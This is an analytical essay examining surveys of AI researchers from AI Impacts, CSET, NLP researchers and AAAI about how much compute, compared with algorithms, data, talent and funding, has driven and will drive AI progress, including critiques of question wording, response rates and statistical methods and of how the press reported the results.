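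On a log scale, a fourfold cut is twice as large as a twofold one. If labs spent all their money on computation, and respondents cared only about how much computation it could buy, their estimated loss of progress should have been twice as large for hardware as for funding. The medians for hardware and funding were 50 and 40 in 2016, and 60 and 35 in 2022. The hardware figure was larger both times, but less than double the funding figure. Relative to the size of the cut, respondents gave funding slightly more weight than cheap hardware, which makes sense because labs also spend money on people and data. So the higher figure for hardware does not show that respondents thought falling prices mattered more than funding.

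The parts of the question also differed in whether they asked about effort or results. For researchers and data, respondents had to imagine half as much effort, while for hardware and algorithms they had to imagine about half as much actual improvement. Halving an effort usually reduces its results by less than half, because people duplicate each other's work and do the most promising things first. In 2016 the two parts about results had the highest medians, at 50, and the parts about researchers, data and funding had lower ones. The pattern was the same in 2022, except that data tied with algorithms.

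The figure for researchers is a 30% loss of progress from halving their number, $R$. If progress is proportional to $R^{\gamma}$, then $0.5^{\gamma}=0.7$, so $\gamma$ is about 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers would have produced about 40% more progress. Respondents who believed this could still think that researchers were indispensable, as long as they thought that, of 1,000 researchers, the second 500 contributed less than the first 500.

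The fairest comparison in the survey is between hardware and algorithms, because both parts of the question cut the rate of improvement. The two tied in 2016. Hardware was ten points ahead in 2022, and in 2023 it came first while algorithms were one of the bottom two. None of the three waves suggests that conference authors thought cheaper hardware mattered less than better algorithms. The change in 2023 might reflect the new fame of large language models, the wider range of conferences in that wave, or chance. The wider range is a less likely explanation, because Grace and colleagues found that authors from the original two conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample, although they do not mention checking this question.

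Even this comparison is imperfect. The hardware part gives exact factors and mentions the log scale, but "half as much progress in AI algorithms" has no scale. If better methods had made training 100 times as efficient over the decade, half as much progress could mean a gain of 50 times, which keeps 85% of the progress on a log scale, or a gain of 10 times, which keeps 50%. The hint that insights would be half as frequent supports the second reading if each insight multiplies efficiency by about the same amount. Respondents who took the first reading were considering a far smaller cut than for hardware, and would have given a lower answer for algorithms even if they thought the two equally important.

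### Worked examples, zeros and hundreds

The worked examples could also have raised the answers for hardware. People who are unsure of a number tend to stay close to one they have just read, and the highest figure in the examples, 75, was in the hardware part. There is good evidence that examples can affect answers in surveys about AI. Grace and colleagues mention an experiment by the forecasting researcher Ezra Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was put, and were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of unlikely events.

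However, if the examples had simply anchored the answers, higher examples should have produced higher medians, and the 2016 results don't show that pattern. The part about researchers offered the second-highest example, 50, but had the lowest median, while the part about algorithms offered only 20 and tied for the highest median. The example of 75 may still have raised the hardware figure, and the cleanest test would be to give half of the respondents the question without it. AI Impacts prints the 2022 question without worked examples, but may have abridged it, since nearly all the questions were the same as in 2016. If respondents didn't see the 75 in 2022, it can't explain their median of 60.

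A more serious problem is that in 2023, for all five inputs, many more people answered exactly 0% or exactly 100% than was expected by Grace and colleagues, who suggest that some people may have misunderstood the question.

Some of these extreme answers could be sincere. A respondent might put 0% for funding because she thinks academics would have had the important ideas anyway, or 100% for hardware because she thinks deep learning would never have worked at the old prices. The second belief fits the question poorly, since prices would still have fallen by a factor of 5. Other respondents may have answered backwards. The question was how much *less* progress there would have been, and someone in a hurry could have written how much there would still have been. A person who thought more expensive chips would have made no difference would then have written 100% instead of 0%.

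This kind of mistake can move a median a long way. If 90 of 100 hypothetical respondents gave answers spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the other ten wrote 100, the median would be about 56. If those ten meant 0, the correct median would be about 44. A shift of that size would be enough to move the hardware figure from above the 46% benchmark to below it.

Backwards answers also make the inputs look more alike. Someone who means 25 writes 75, and vice versa, so if enough people do it, every median moves towards 50. Inputs that respondents thought unimportant would then look more important, and those they thought crucial would look less so.

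AI Impacts could not filter out these answers as it did for other questions. For instance, when people gave the probability that something would have happened by each of several dates, the figure for a later date could not be lower than for an earlier one. About 7% of respondents in 2023 broke this rule at least once, and the team removed those answers. But any number from 0 to 100 is a possible answer to the sensitivity question, and the team excluded none of the 2023 answers to it. Comparing each person's three answers might help, because someone who wrote 100 three times probably misread the question, while someone who wrote 100 for hardware and 20 for the other two may have meant it. The anonymised data are public, and Tom Adamczewski's *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* includes open-source code for working with them.

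Grace answers complaints about the survey's methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). One complaint, raised about the figures on human extinction, was that the survey showed each question to only some of the respondents. She replies that the survey had four questions about such outcomes, that everyone who finished it had answered two of them, and that all four produced similar answers. The survey therefore did not rely on one small group or one wording.

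Only part of this defence carries over to the sensitivity question. Because AI Impacts assigned the parts at random, the people who answered about hardware should resemble the rest of the respondents, and the smaller groups mainly make the estimates less precise. But each wave used only one wording of each part, so nobody knows how much the answers depend on it. Wording made a large difference elsewhere in the survey. In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at all *tasks* by 2047, but at all *occupations* only by 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If wording can shift a forecast by almost 70 years, a different wording might also change the ten-point difference between hardware and algorithms.

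### Cheap hardware is only part of compute

In the preprint, Grace and colleagues wrote that the fairly even spread across the five inputs in the 2023 answers "cuts against a common narrative" in which progress in cheap computing is the dominant driver of AI progress. The journal version omits this remark.

The evenness of the results is evidence against the idea that cheap hardware was the only driver. Anyone who believed that would have answered close to 0% for algorithms and data, and most respondents answered much higher. The evenness is only weak evidence about whether hardware was the most important of several drivers. When inputs multiply, each can account for a large loss, and backwards answers would have evened out the results further. Hardware also ranked first in that wave.

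The hardware part of the question does not mention budgets, so the amount of compute it implies depends on how respondents expected spending to change. With unchanged budgets, labs would have had a quarter of the compute by the end of the period. Labs might have spent more to make up for the higher price, but they might also have spent less because more expensive chips made AI a worse investment. If budgets had halved, labs would have had an eighth of the compute. A respondent who thought cheap hardware had attracted the investment could reasonably give a loss of progress well above 46%, which may be another reason why the 2022 median was so high.

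Spending falls under the funding part, which got a lower median than hardware in both 2016 and 2022. This doesn't show that researchers thought bigger budgets mattered less than cheaper chips, because the funding part covers everything a lab pays for, including salaries and data as well as chips. The cut it describes is also much milder than it seems, because budgets for training AI systems were growing quickly.

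Suppose spending on the largest training runs rose 100-fold over the decade (an invented figure). Halving it throughout would leave a 50-fold rise by the end. That keeps 85% of the growth on a log scale, so someone who thought progress depended only on the logarithm of spending should have answered 15%. The medians of 40% and 35% were more than twice that. To match the hardware part, the survey would have had to describe spending that rose only about 12-fold, a cut of about 88% in the final year.

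AI Impacts did not ask about a cut like that. The sensitivity question can show that researchers valued falling hardware prices, and it is some evidence that they valued money in general, but it doesn't measure how much of the decade's progress they credited to growing training budgets.

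## The CSET survey of 2022: compute credited for the past, algorithms expected to lead

In the summer of 2022, while AI Impacts was running its second ESPAI, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, surveyed AI researchers in the United States. It asked them what had driven progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next. One of the factors was "more compute", which covers bigger budgets as well as cheaper chips. The researchers gave compute more credit than any other factor for past progress, but expected better algorithms to contribute most in the next decade.

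CSET ran the survey with Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence. Micah Musser and four colleagues published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and Gelles and colleagues followed with their conference paper. Proposals for a National AI Research Resource, a shared public facility offering computing power and data, would have cost $2.25 billion and were based on the assumption that a lack of compute was holding researchers back. Both teams wanted to know whether researchers agreed.

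### 31,000 addresses and 533 answers

CSET invited people from two lists. The first had 27,172 authors with US affiliations who had published in 20 leading AI conferences and journals between 2016 and 2021. Academics dominate such venues, so CSET added a second list of 3,894 people found through LinkedIn, who worked as AI or machine learning engineers or held technical jobs at 46 AI startups. A screening question excluded anyone who did not work on AI systems at least some of the time.

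CSET ran three pilot rounds in the spring of 2022, then sent most of the invitations in June and a small follow-up in July. It received 410 complete responses and 123 partial ones, and used both. Of the 410 people who finished, 274 (67%) worked in academia, 120 (29%) in industry and 14 (3%) in government. Computer vision and natural language processing were the most common fields.

If CSET wrote to every address on both lists, its response rate was about 1.7%. AI Impacts got 17% from conference authors that summer. When Musser presented the results on 25 May 2023 in CSET's webinar *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI?*, the moderator asked why anyone should trust a survey with so few replies. Musser replied that many of the addresses were probably dead, and that the number of answers matters much more than the response rate.

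Dead addresses make a response rate look lower than it is. A large number of answers reduces random error, which for 410 people is at most about five percentage points either way, but it doesn't correct the bias that can arise when people choose whether to reply. If researchers with modest computing needs were twice as likely to answer as heavy users, ten times as many replies would have reduced the random error but left the same bias.

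The sample seems to have been varied, at least. Of the university email domains that Gelles and colleagues checked, 35% belonged to institutions in the world's top 50 and 32% to ones ranked below 200, although their count includes people who were invited but did not respond. CSET also collected 47 responses through professional networks. It left these out of the published analysis, but found that including them changed none of the core results.

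### Compute drops from first place to fourth

These are the shares who strongly agreed that each of CSET's five factors had driven AI progress in the past decade, or would drive it in the next:

| Factor | Past decade | Next decade | Change (points) | Significant at p < 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More compute | 59% | 40% | −19 | Yes |
| More or better data | 47% | 44% | −3 | No |
| Greater support for AI projects | 33% | 42% | +9 | No |
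| More researchers in the field | 32% | 35% | +3 | No |
| Better algorithms | 31% | 53% | +22 | Yes |

Respondents credited compute most for the past decade's progress, by 12 points, and algorithms least. This is evidence against the idea that AI researchers habitually play down compute in favour of clever methods. ESPAI respondents also put hardware ahead of algorithms in 2022, but by a smaller margin.

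Algorithms led expectations for the next decade by nine percentage points, and compute came fourth. Data, support and compute were within four points of each other, so their order means little. Musser said at the webinar that compute had the lowest share, but "more researchers" was lower, at 35%.

The average share across the five factors was 40% for the past decade and 43% for the next. Compute fell from far above the average to only slightly below it. Because the average did not fall, compute's drop can't be explained by a general reluctance to agree strongly with statements about the future.

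*The AI innovation race*, an article by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that 59% of respondents thought progress was "primarily driven by computing power" and that 40% expected compute to be the main driver in future. This misreads the survey, because respondents rated each factor separately. The shares for the past decade add up to 202%, so respondents strongly agreed with about two factors on average, and some of the 59% may have thought data mattered more than compute.

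Anyone who strongly agreed about the past but only agreed about the future would have lowered the second figure, so the 19-point drop doesn't mean that a fifth of respondents turned against compute. Gelles and colleagues describe the result more carefully, writing that most respondents expected compute's role to stay the same or decrease.

### How the test works

To check whether chance could explain the changes, Gelles and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test, which compares two sets of ratings without assuming that the steps on the scale are equal in size. It takes every possible pair made up of one rating from each set and counts how often the first is higher, with ties counting as half. With $m$ ratings in one set and $n$ in the other, the test statistic $U$ is that count, and

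$$\frac{U}{mn}$$

is the chance that a rating drawn at random from the first set beats one drawn from the second. If the two sets follow the same distribution, this should be close to 0.5. For a rough idea of the size of the shift, suppose there were only two possible answers, "strongly agree" and everything else. A past rating of compute would then beat a future one with a probability of 0.595. The real test used the full scale.

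Gelles and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which reduces the risk of false positives when researchers run many tests. With five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 23% chance that at least one will look significant even if nothing has changed. The correction multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. The p-values for the shifts in compute and algorithms were still below 0.001 after the correction.

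The Mann–Whitney test is meant for two separate groups of people, but here the same people rated both decades, so the test ignores who changed their mind. Suppose 100 people answer, and the number who strongly agree that support for AI projects matters rises from 33 to 42 between the two decades. If nine people moved up and nobody moved down, a change like that would happen by chance less than once in 200 times. If 42 moved up and 33 moved down, the change could easily be chance. A paired test would distinguish these cases, but Mann–Whitney gives the same result for both.

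People who rate a factor highly for one decade probably tend to rate it highly for the other, which would make the unpaired test too cautious. The results for compute and algorithms should therefore remain significant under a paired test. The nine-point rise in support might also be a real change, so the lack of a significant result there is poor evidence that opinion stayed the same. CSET could not release individual answers under the project's ethics rules, so outsiders can't run the paired test.

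### What respondents needed for their own work

Respondents rated compute much lower when CSET asked about their own projects. Each person picked their project from the previous five years that had contributed most to their field, and rated how important different factors were to its success. "Specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" was very or extremely important to 90%, "large amounts of compute" to 52%, and "unique data" to 51%.

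The survey's wording favours talent over compute, because nearly all research takes skill but the compute item refers only to large amounts. A doctoral student whose project needed eight chips for a month could fairly say that large amounts of compute were unimportant, even though the project would have failed without the chips. The talent item would have matched the compute item more closely if it had said "exceptionally talented people".

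CSET also asked what people would spend the extra money on first if the budget of their current or latest project doubled. About half (52%) would hire researchers, programmers or engineers, about a fifth would buy more or better compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. This question avoids the problem with the wording because people had to choose, but their choice depends on what they already have and what it costs them. Among academics, 82% used computers on their own premises, which their institutions had usually paid for already. A researcher with free access to a university cluster might spend new money on a colleague even if she couldn't do her work without the cluster.

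CSET also asked respondents how often in the past two years they had rejected, revised or abandoned projects because they lacked compute, data or available researchers. All three happened more often for lack of data than for lack of compute. A shortage of researchers caused more rejections and abandonments than a shortage of compute, but there was no significant difference for revisions. Still, 76% of respondents had revised projects at least "sometimes" because they lacked compute, although 43% had never rejected one for that reason. Perhaps a compute shortage is easier to work around than a data shortage, because a team short of chips can still train a smaller model.

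These answers also leave out every project that people never considered. In AIhub's *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024), Rebecca Gelles and Ronnie Kinoshita said they had expected researchers to put compute above everything else. They now think that academics with little compute have settled into subfields and projects that don't need much. One CSET respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked". Such a person reports no compute constraint, even though compute has shaped their whole research agenda.

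Other researchers use a great deal of compute that somebody else paid for. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) counted 65 papers at NeurIPS 2021, about 3% of the total, that investigated or experimented on BERT, a language model that Google had trained and released in 2018. These researchers may have needed only a few chips, but they could not have done the work without Google's training run.

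What limits a typical project can differ from what drives the field, and respondents seem to have distinguished the two. Talent was very important to 90% of them in their own work, but only 32% strongly agreed that more researchers had driven the field's progress. About a fifth would buy compute first, but 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress. Part of the contrast comes from the wording, since a field can need talent without needing more people. The rest can be explained with an invented field of 100 teams, in which 95 would hire someone first and five would buy chips first. A survey would show talent as the main priority, but if those five teams build the systems by which everyone measures progress, their shortage of chips could still be what holds the field back.

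### Heavy users saw compute differently

CSET measured compute use in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that runs most AI work. Academics reported spending much less money than people in industry on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups did not differ significantly in GPU-hours.

Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more than the cost figures, because more respondents could supply them (332, against 261 for cost) and because costs are hard to compare when academics get discounts or use machines that are already paid for. But they acknowledge that an hour on an old, slow chip counts for as much as an hour on a new one. Besiroglu and colleagues looked at the hardware reported in 2,333 papers from NeurIPS 2021 and found that teams with industry authors used set-ups five times as powerful as other teams'. Both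 findings can be true, because four chips running for 1,000 hours and 40 chips running for 100 hours both come to 4,000 GPU-hours, but the second set-up is ten times as powerful. If its chips are also newer, it does more calculation in total.

The clearer divide in CSET's data is between heavy and light users of compute. People who used more compute worried more about having enough to contribute to future research, and heavy users in academia worried most. Heavy users also changed their plans more often for lack of compute and were more likely to make it their top budget priority. They agreed more strongly that compute had driven progress in the past decade and would do so in the next.

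Musser gave the webinar audience two possible reasons why compute use varies so much. Some researchers may use little compute because they have little, in which case giving them more would help them catch up. Or they may have chosen topics where extra compute brings small benefits, in which case heavy users would take most of any extra compute offered. He thought the survey results supported the second reason, since the researchers asking for more compute were those who already had the most.

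That inference is weaker than it looks because, as Gelles and Kinoshita suggested, people can get so used to scarcity that they stop noticing it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A researcher with four GPUs would never have planned to train a large model, so she would hardly notice that she lacked the compute to do it.

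CSET's sample also included few people who reported using more than 500,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of 57 chips running continuously for a year. Gelles and colleagues therefore merged this group with the one below it when they charted concern about future access, which makes the people with the most experience of very large training runs hard to pick out.

### Why would compute matter less in future?

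One possible reason for the drop from 59% to 40% is that respondents expected limits on money and energy to constrain the growth in compute. Musser and Andrew Lohn had made this case in CSET's *AI and Compute* (2022). They started from a trend in which the compute used for the largest models doubled every 3.4 months, and assumed that the price of computation halved every two years. The cost of the largest training run would then rise about eightfold a year, going from $10 million to some $24 trillion in seven years. Musser told the webinar that, on their projection, a single run could cost as much as annual US GDP as early as 2026. Gelles and colleagues also cite earlier work by Neil Thompson and others, who warned that expense and environmental harm would make continued growth unrealistic.

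Anyone who accepted such arguments could think compute as useful as ever and still rate it lower for the next decade, because they expected budgets to limit its growth. Besiroglu and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train large models grew by a factor of between hundreds of thousands and tens of millions in a decade. If progress follows the logarithm of compute, and compute grew a millionfold in one decade and a thousandfold in the next, the second decade would add half as much progress as the first, even though each tenfold increase would still add the same amount.

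This reading may be the most interesting one for the compute neglect hypothesis. A respondent who knew how much compute mattered, but expected spending to level off sooner than it did, would have made the mistake the hypothesis describes. Growth did slow, but *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that the training compute of notable models is still doubling roughly every five months, or growing about fivefold a year. Determining whether algorithms took the lead, as respondents expected, would require measurements of both compute and algorithms.

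A related explanation is that respondents may have expected larger models to bring diminishing returns soon. At the webinar, Musser mentioned a recent remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that increasing the number of parameters in models was no longer a feasible way forward, but Altman said this in 2023, months after the survey, so it can't have influenced the answers. Returns to compute were also already diminishing in the 2010s, when each equal step forward took several times as much compute as the last, and developers kept progress going by multiplying their budgets. Diminishing returns would lower compute's future role only if they became worse or if budgets stopped keeping up, and in the second case the explanation would again be cost.

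In the full CSET report, Musser and colleagues caution that the predicted shift to algorithms "could be a reflection of the researchers' own interests", in a passage that Gilbert + Tobin quote at length. Researchers tend to find progress through brute force less interesting and less valuable than progress that needs their knowledge and creativity. Musser and colleagues allude to the "bitter lesson" that more compute often beats ingenuity, and suggest that researchers have perhaps still not fully absorbed it. Computer vision was the most common field among CSET's respondents. Sutton, who named the lesson, wrote that the field had dropped its early methods of searching images for edges and other hand-picked features in favour of neural networks with far less built in.

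This explanation fits only some of the answers. Researchers who wanted to flatter their own contribution should have rated algorithms highly for the past as well, but they ranked them last. They might also have favoured "more researchers in the field", which came last for the next decade. It is plausible that the record of the 2010s was too plain to deny and that forecasts leave more room for wishful thinking. But self-interest could also lead researchers to favour compute. Heavy users of compute, who gain most if it is important, rated it higher for both decades. They may have been biased, or they may have known more about what large training runs can do.

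The drop may also partly reflect who answered the survey. Two thirds of those who finished it were academics, and many of the rest were engineers at ordinary companies. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites a rough estimate that frontier AI companies have thousands of technical staff. If as many as 1,000 of them had been on CSET's lists, a response rate of 1.7% would have produced about 17 answers. People outside those companies could see that training runs were getting expensive, but knew less about how much the companies planned to spend. This would help explain the drop if insiders expected budgets to keep growing, and the answers from heavy users weakly support that.

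These explanations are compatible, and CSET did not ask respondents for their reasons. Expected limits on spending seem the best-supported explanation, because the argument was circulating before the survey and predicts a fall for compute in particular. It explains less well why strong agreement about algorithms rose by 22 points. Some respondents may have reasoned that if compute could no longer drive progress, something else would have to for progress to continue. They may also have overlooked how much compute new algorithms need. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that some of the most consequential algorithmic advances work differently at small and large scale, so researchers need large amounts of compute to check them.

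### A survey of typical researchers and a policy about exceptional models

CSET concluded from the survey that compute is not an "all-purpose lever" for promoting AI progress, and that in some ways talent matters more. It advised policymakers to combine any compute measures with policies to develop talent. It also warned that offering large-scale compute to everyone might widen existing gaps, since heavy users were the most eager for more. Musser went further in *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, calling for higher caps on skilled immigration and better education and training.

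CSET had made similar recommendations before the survey. The summary of *AI and Compute* favoured attracting and developing researchers over simply outspending rivals on compute if progress came to depend more on algorithms and hardware design. Some of the survey's evidence is less favourable to this advice. When CSET asked which resources from the government would be useful, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute, 238 chose data and 148 chose technical staff. Compute thus ranked ahead of data and technical staff, which respondents said they lacked more often. Gelles and colleagues suggest that researchers like flexible resources, and that compute can run any project while staff chosen by the government might not be much help. Researchers might also doubt that the government can supply talent but be confident that it can buy chips.

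Tim Hwang, who moderated the webinar, raised the main objection with Musser. Most AI researchers may well need little compute, but language models, the most important advance of recent years, need a great deal. A survey that weights every researcher equally provides little information about the few projects that extend what AI can do.

Musser accepted that language models were exceptional. In The Hill he argued that charts of rising compute give a distorted picture of the field, because about 75% of the 25 most recent entries in a widely used database of notable models were language models, while far fewer than three quarters of AI researchers work on them. The same numbers support Hwang if most of the progress happens in the notable models. Academics had largely left that area by then. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic labs produced about 65% of large-scale models in the early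 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Of 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, industry labs alone made 16 and academic institutions alone made one.

Musser replied to Hwang by questioning whether language models were as important to national security as people assumed, since China had moved quickly to regulate them and its economy depended more on manufacturing. He also said that governments don't usually try to guess which basic research will prove useful, but spread money widely and leave industry to scale up whatever works. His second point is a sensible argument for funding many kinds of research, but it doesn't show that talent limits the most advanced systems more than compute does. The survey couldn't have shown that either, because its respondents were mostly people who build smaller systems. Four years after CSET collected its answers, *Verifying Restrictions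 on Frontier AI Research* still described the extent to which compute holds back frontier research as "not publicly established".

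## Surveys on whether more compute would be enough, 2022 to 2026

CSET asked researchers how much compute had mattered and would matter. Other survey teams have asked about the much stronger claim that more compute and data, used with existing methods, would be enough to reach some distant goal. Large majorities rejected this claim in 2022 and 2025, and journalists often misreported the 2025 result as a judgment about compute itself.

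### Language researchers on scale, and on each other

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022). They ran the survey in May and June 2022, when the largest language models included OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. They aimed to reach active researchers, meaning anyone with at least two recent papers in the field's main conferences and journals. By their count, 6,323 people qualified, and 327 of them (about 5%) completed the survey. Of these, 73% were academics and 58% lived in the United States. More than a third had heard about the survey on Twitter, which Michael and colleagues suspect was one of the largest sources of bias.

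Respondents said whether they agreed that, with all the compute and data "that could come to exist this century", scaling up established existing techniques would be enough "to practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Only 17% of those who took a side agreed, even weakly.

Respondents could imagine all the hardware that anyone might own by 2100, so they had no reason to disagree merely because they expected budgets to run out, as some of CSET's respondents may have done. But the statement covers *any* important problem, so someone who expected existing techniques to solve 95 of the field's 100 most important problems had to disagree because of the other five.

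In the same survey, 57% agreed that recent work on large-scale models was a significant step towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that Michael and colleagues left respondents to define. Only 17% accepted the scaling statement, so roughly 40% or more of respondents thought large-scale modelling was a significant step towards AGI but would not be enough even for language.

Respondents also chose where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from. The most popular answer, with 33%, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks, ahead of improvements in machine learning algorithms, better data collection and labelling, and "hardware and data scaling". Respondents could pick only one answer, so the results rank the options against each other, which CSET's separate ratings do not. However, the question doesn't show how respondents viewed compute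 alone, because it combined hardware and data in one option.

Seventy-two percent of respondents also agreed that the field focused too much on scaling up models. People could hold this view about priorities without doubting that scaling worked. An academic might expect bigger models to keep improving and companies to build them anyway, and conclude that everyone else should work on something different. Respondents who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence (a rank correlation of 0.43) and to worry about the carbon footprint of training (0.38).

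After each group of statements, respondents predicted what share of their colleagues would agree, choosing from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on). Michael and colleagues averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges. The average prediction for the scaling statement was 47%, which was 30 points higher than the share who actually agreed. This was the largest gap for any statement in the survey.

Part of the gap could come from guessing. A respondent who didn't know what colleagues thought would sensibly choose the middle range, which pulls the average prediction towards 50% when real opinion is lopsided. For example, 82% agreed that NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences, while the average prediction was 53%. But guessing probably doesn't explain the whole 30 points. If each respondent had either known the truth and chosen 0–20%, or guessed and chosen 40–60%, an average of 47% would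 require more than nine in ten to have guessed, but the predictions varied a lot.

The neighbouring statements are better evidence that respondents really misjudged their colleagues' views. Half of respondents agreed that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax trees, would be necessary for some important problems, and 51% said the same of strong assumptions built in by experts. Random guesses would have averaged very close to these figures, but respondents' average predictions were at least 12 points too low. Respondents thus overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale and underestimated their support for the main alternatives.

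They made a similar mistake about future advances, expecting "hardware and data scaling" to be the most popular answer. This result is a little less certain because a fifth of respondents ranked "Other" as most likely to be the top answer, although hardly anyone had chosen it. Michael and colleagues reversed these respondents' rankings, assuming they had ordered the options backwards. The same kind of error may explain the many answers of 0 and 100 in ESPAI.

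The typical respondent doubted that scale would be enough but believed that about half the field thought otherwise. This may be because researchers infer what their colleagues believe from what they build. The staff of a laboratory that trains a larger model every year seem to believe that size will solve everything, but they need only believe that a larger model is the best next step. Michael and colleagues add that public discussion of scaling may not have reflected the views of the research community. They also say that researchers who misjudge their field waste effort defending views that most readers already hold.

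This matters for compute neglect because arguments about forecasting often appeal to impressions of what AI researchers think. The survey shows that belief in scale was rare among NLP researchers in 2022, although they themselves thought it was common. It does not show that they undervalued compute, because nobody asked them how much progress compute would bring if it did not solve everything.

### The AAAI survey of 2025

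In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Francesca Rossi, then its president, had chosen 24 experienced researchers to write about 17 topics, from reasoning to geopolitics. AAAI also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people responded. Of these, 67% were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research; 53% were in North America. Rossi's introduction does not give the number of people invited.

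Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce AGI. AAAI took this to suggest doubts about whether current machine learning paradigms are sufficient.

The 76% may be based on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on embodied AI, such as robots. Most percentages in the chapters on AI agents and on ethics and safety are consistent with totals of 167 and 160 respondents, respectively. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% is based on about 150 to 260 answers. It would still be a clear majority, since random error would be at most about seven points either way. The larger concern is that people with strong opinions about AGI were probably the most likely to choose that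 topic.

It is unclear whether selection made doubt look more or less common than it was. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. If that happened here, doubt was even more common among AI researchers in general. But AAAI's community includes specialists in logic, planning and robotics, many of whom have built careers on the idea that AI needs something besides large neural networks.

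Other answers in the survey suggest that many respondents thought symbolic AI and new kinds of neural network were missing. Symbolic AI works with explicit rules and logical steps, whereas a neural network picks up patterns from data. When AAAI asked what minimum percentage of symbolic techniques human-level reasoning would require, 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. Research on new kinds of neural network was rated important by 73% for making systems factually reliable and by 77% for making them trustworthy.

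The symbolic figure is hard to interpret because nobody can measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. If a language model writes a short program to solve a problem, runs it and reads the result, the program is entirely symbolic, but the decision to write it came from a neural network. AAAI's report lists calculators and formal planning systems among the tools that language models can use to check facts. One respondent might count such tools towards the 50%, while another might count only logic built into a system's core.

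The panel's chapters give similar reasons. The chapter on reasoning argues that language models produce plausible conclusions but, unlike older logical methods, cannot guarantee that they are correct. The chapter on embodied AI argues that a system that only reads text or watches video mostly learns correlations, whereas a robot can act, see what happens and revise its ideas about causes. It concedes that a body is not strictly necessary for this. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* summarises other weaknesses that the panel identified: poor long-term planning, an inability to keep learning after training, and no human-like memory for events.

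These are all arguments that present methods leave something out, and none implies that compute is unimportant. In the introduction, Rossi describes AI research as increasingly tied to large amounts of specialised hardware, and names access to that hardware as a reason researchers move to companies. The panel's list of research challenges also includes the open question of whether human-level reasoning will take breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods.

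### From "current approaches" to "more compute"

Journalists reworded the AAAI result in several ways, and each version changed what respondents seemed to have rejected. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* reported that 76% doubted "adding more computing power and data to current AI models". TechSpot also ran the story as *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, which drops the qualifier "alone". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported that respondents doubted scaling up large language models. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds", merging the 24 authors with the survey respondents.

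TechSpot's first wording is a fair guess at what "scaling up" means, since scaling usually means more compute and data. But TechSpot then presents the answers as a verdict on compute itself, when respondents had judged only whether scaling would be enough. "A losing strategy" also suggests that respondents had compared more compute with some other use of the money, but AAAI's question included no alternative.

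The phrase "current approaches" is even vaguer. AI Impacts faced the same problem in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* (2019), where it defined "current methods" as known techniques that involve no "qualitatively new ideas" and admitted that this definition was imprecise. People who worked on an advance will often consider it qualitatively new even when others see it as a small adjustment.

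By early 2025, it was unclear in practice which methods counted as "current approaches". 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* (2025) names four drivers of progress: larger base models, training models to reason, giving models more time to think before answering, and software that lets them carry out multi-step tasks. Building larger base models is clearly scaling. The other three were "current" in that they had all appeared by the time AAAI published its results, but a respondent could reasonably have seen any of them as a departure from simply making models bigger. AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions models trained to reason, alongside hybrids of neural and symbolic AI, as research meant to fix the weaknesses of existing systems. A respondent who saw reasoning models that way would have left them out of "current approaches".

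A model that thinks for longer uses more compute on each answer. But TechSpot's article reported researchers' doubts about more computing power and then presented longer thinking as an alternative to scaling. Someone who shared that view could have answered "unlikely" while still expecting AGI to come from a large increase in the compute used to run models rather than train them.

### What a respondent who answers "unlikely" has to believe

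The importance of compute to progress does not imply that more compute would be enough, or vice versa. Suppose AGI needs a 10¹⁰-fold increase in effective compute, but developers can increase training compute only 10⁶-fold before money or electricity runs out. Better algorithms must then supply the remaining factor of 10⁴. On a log scale, compute contributes 60% of the gain and algorithms 40%, so compute is the larger contributor even though it is not enough on its own.

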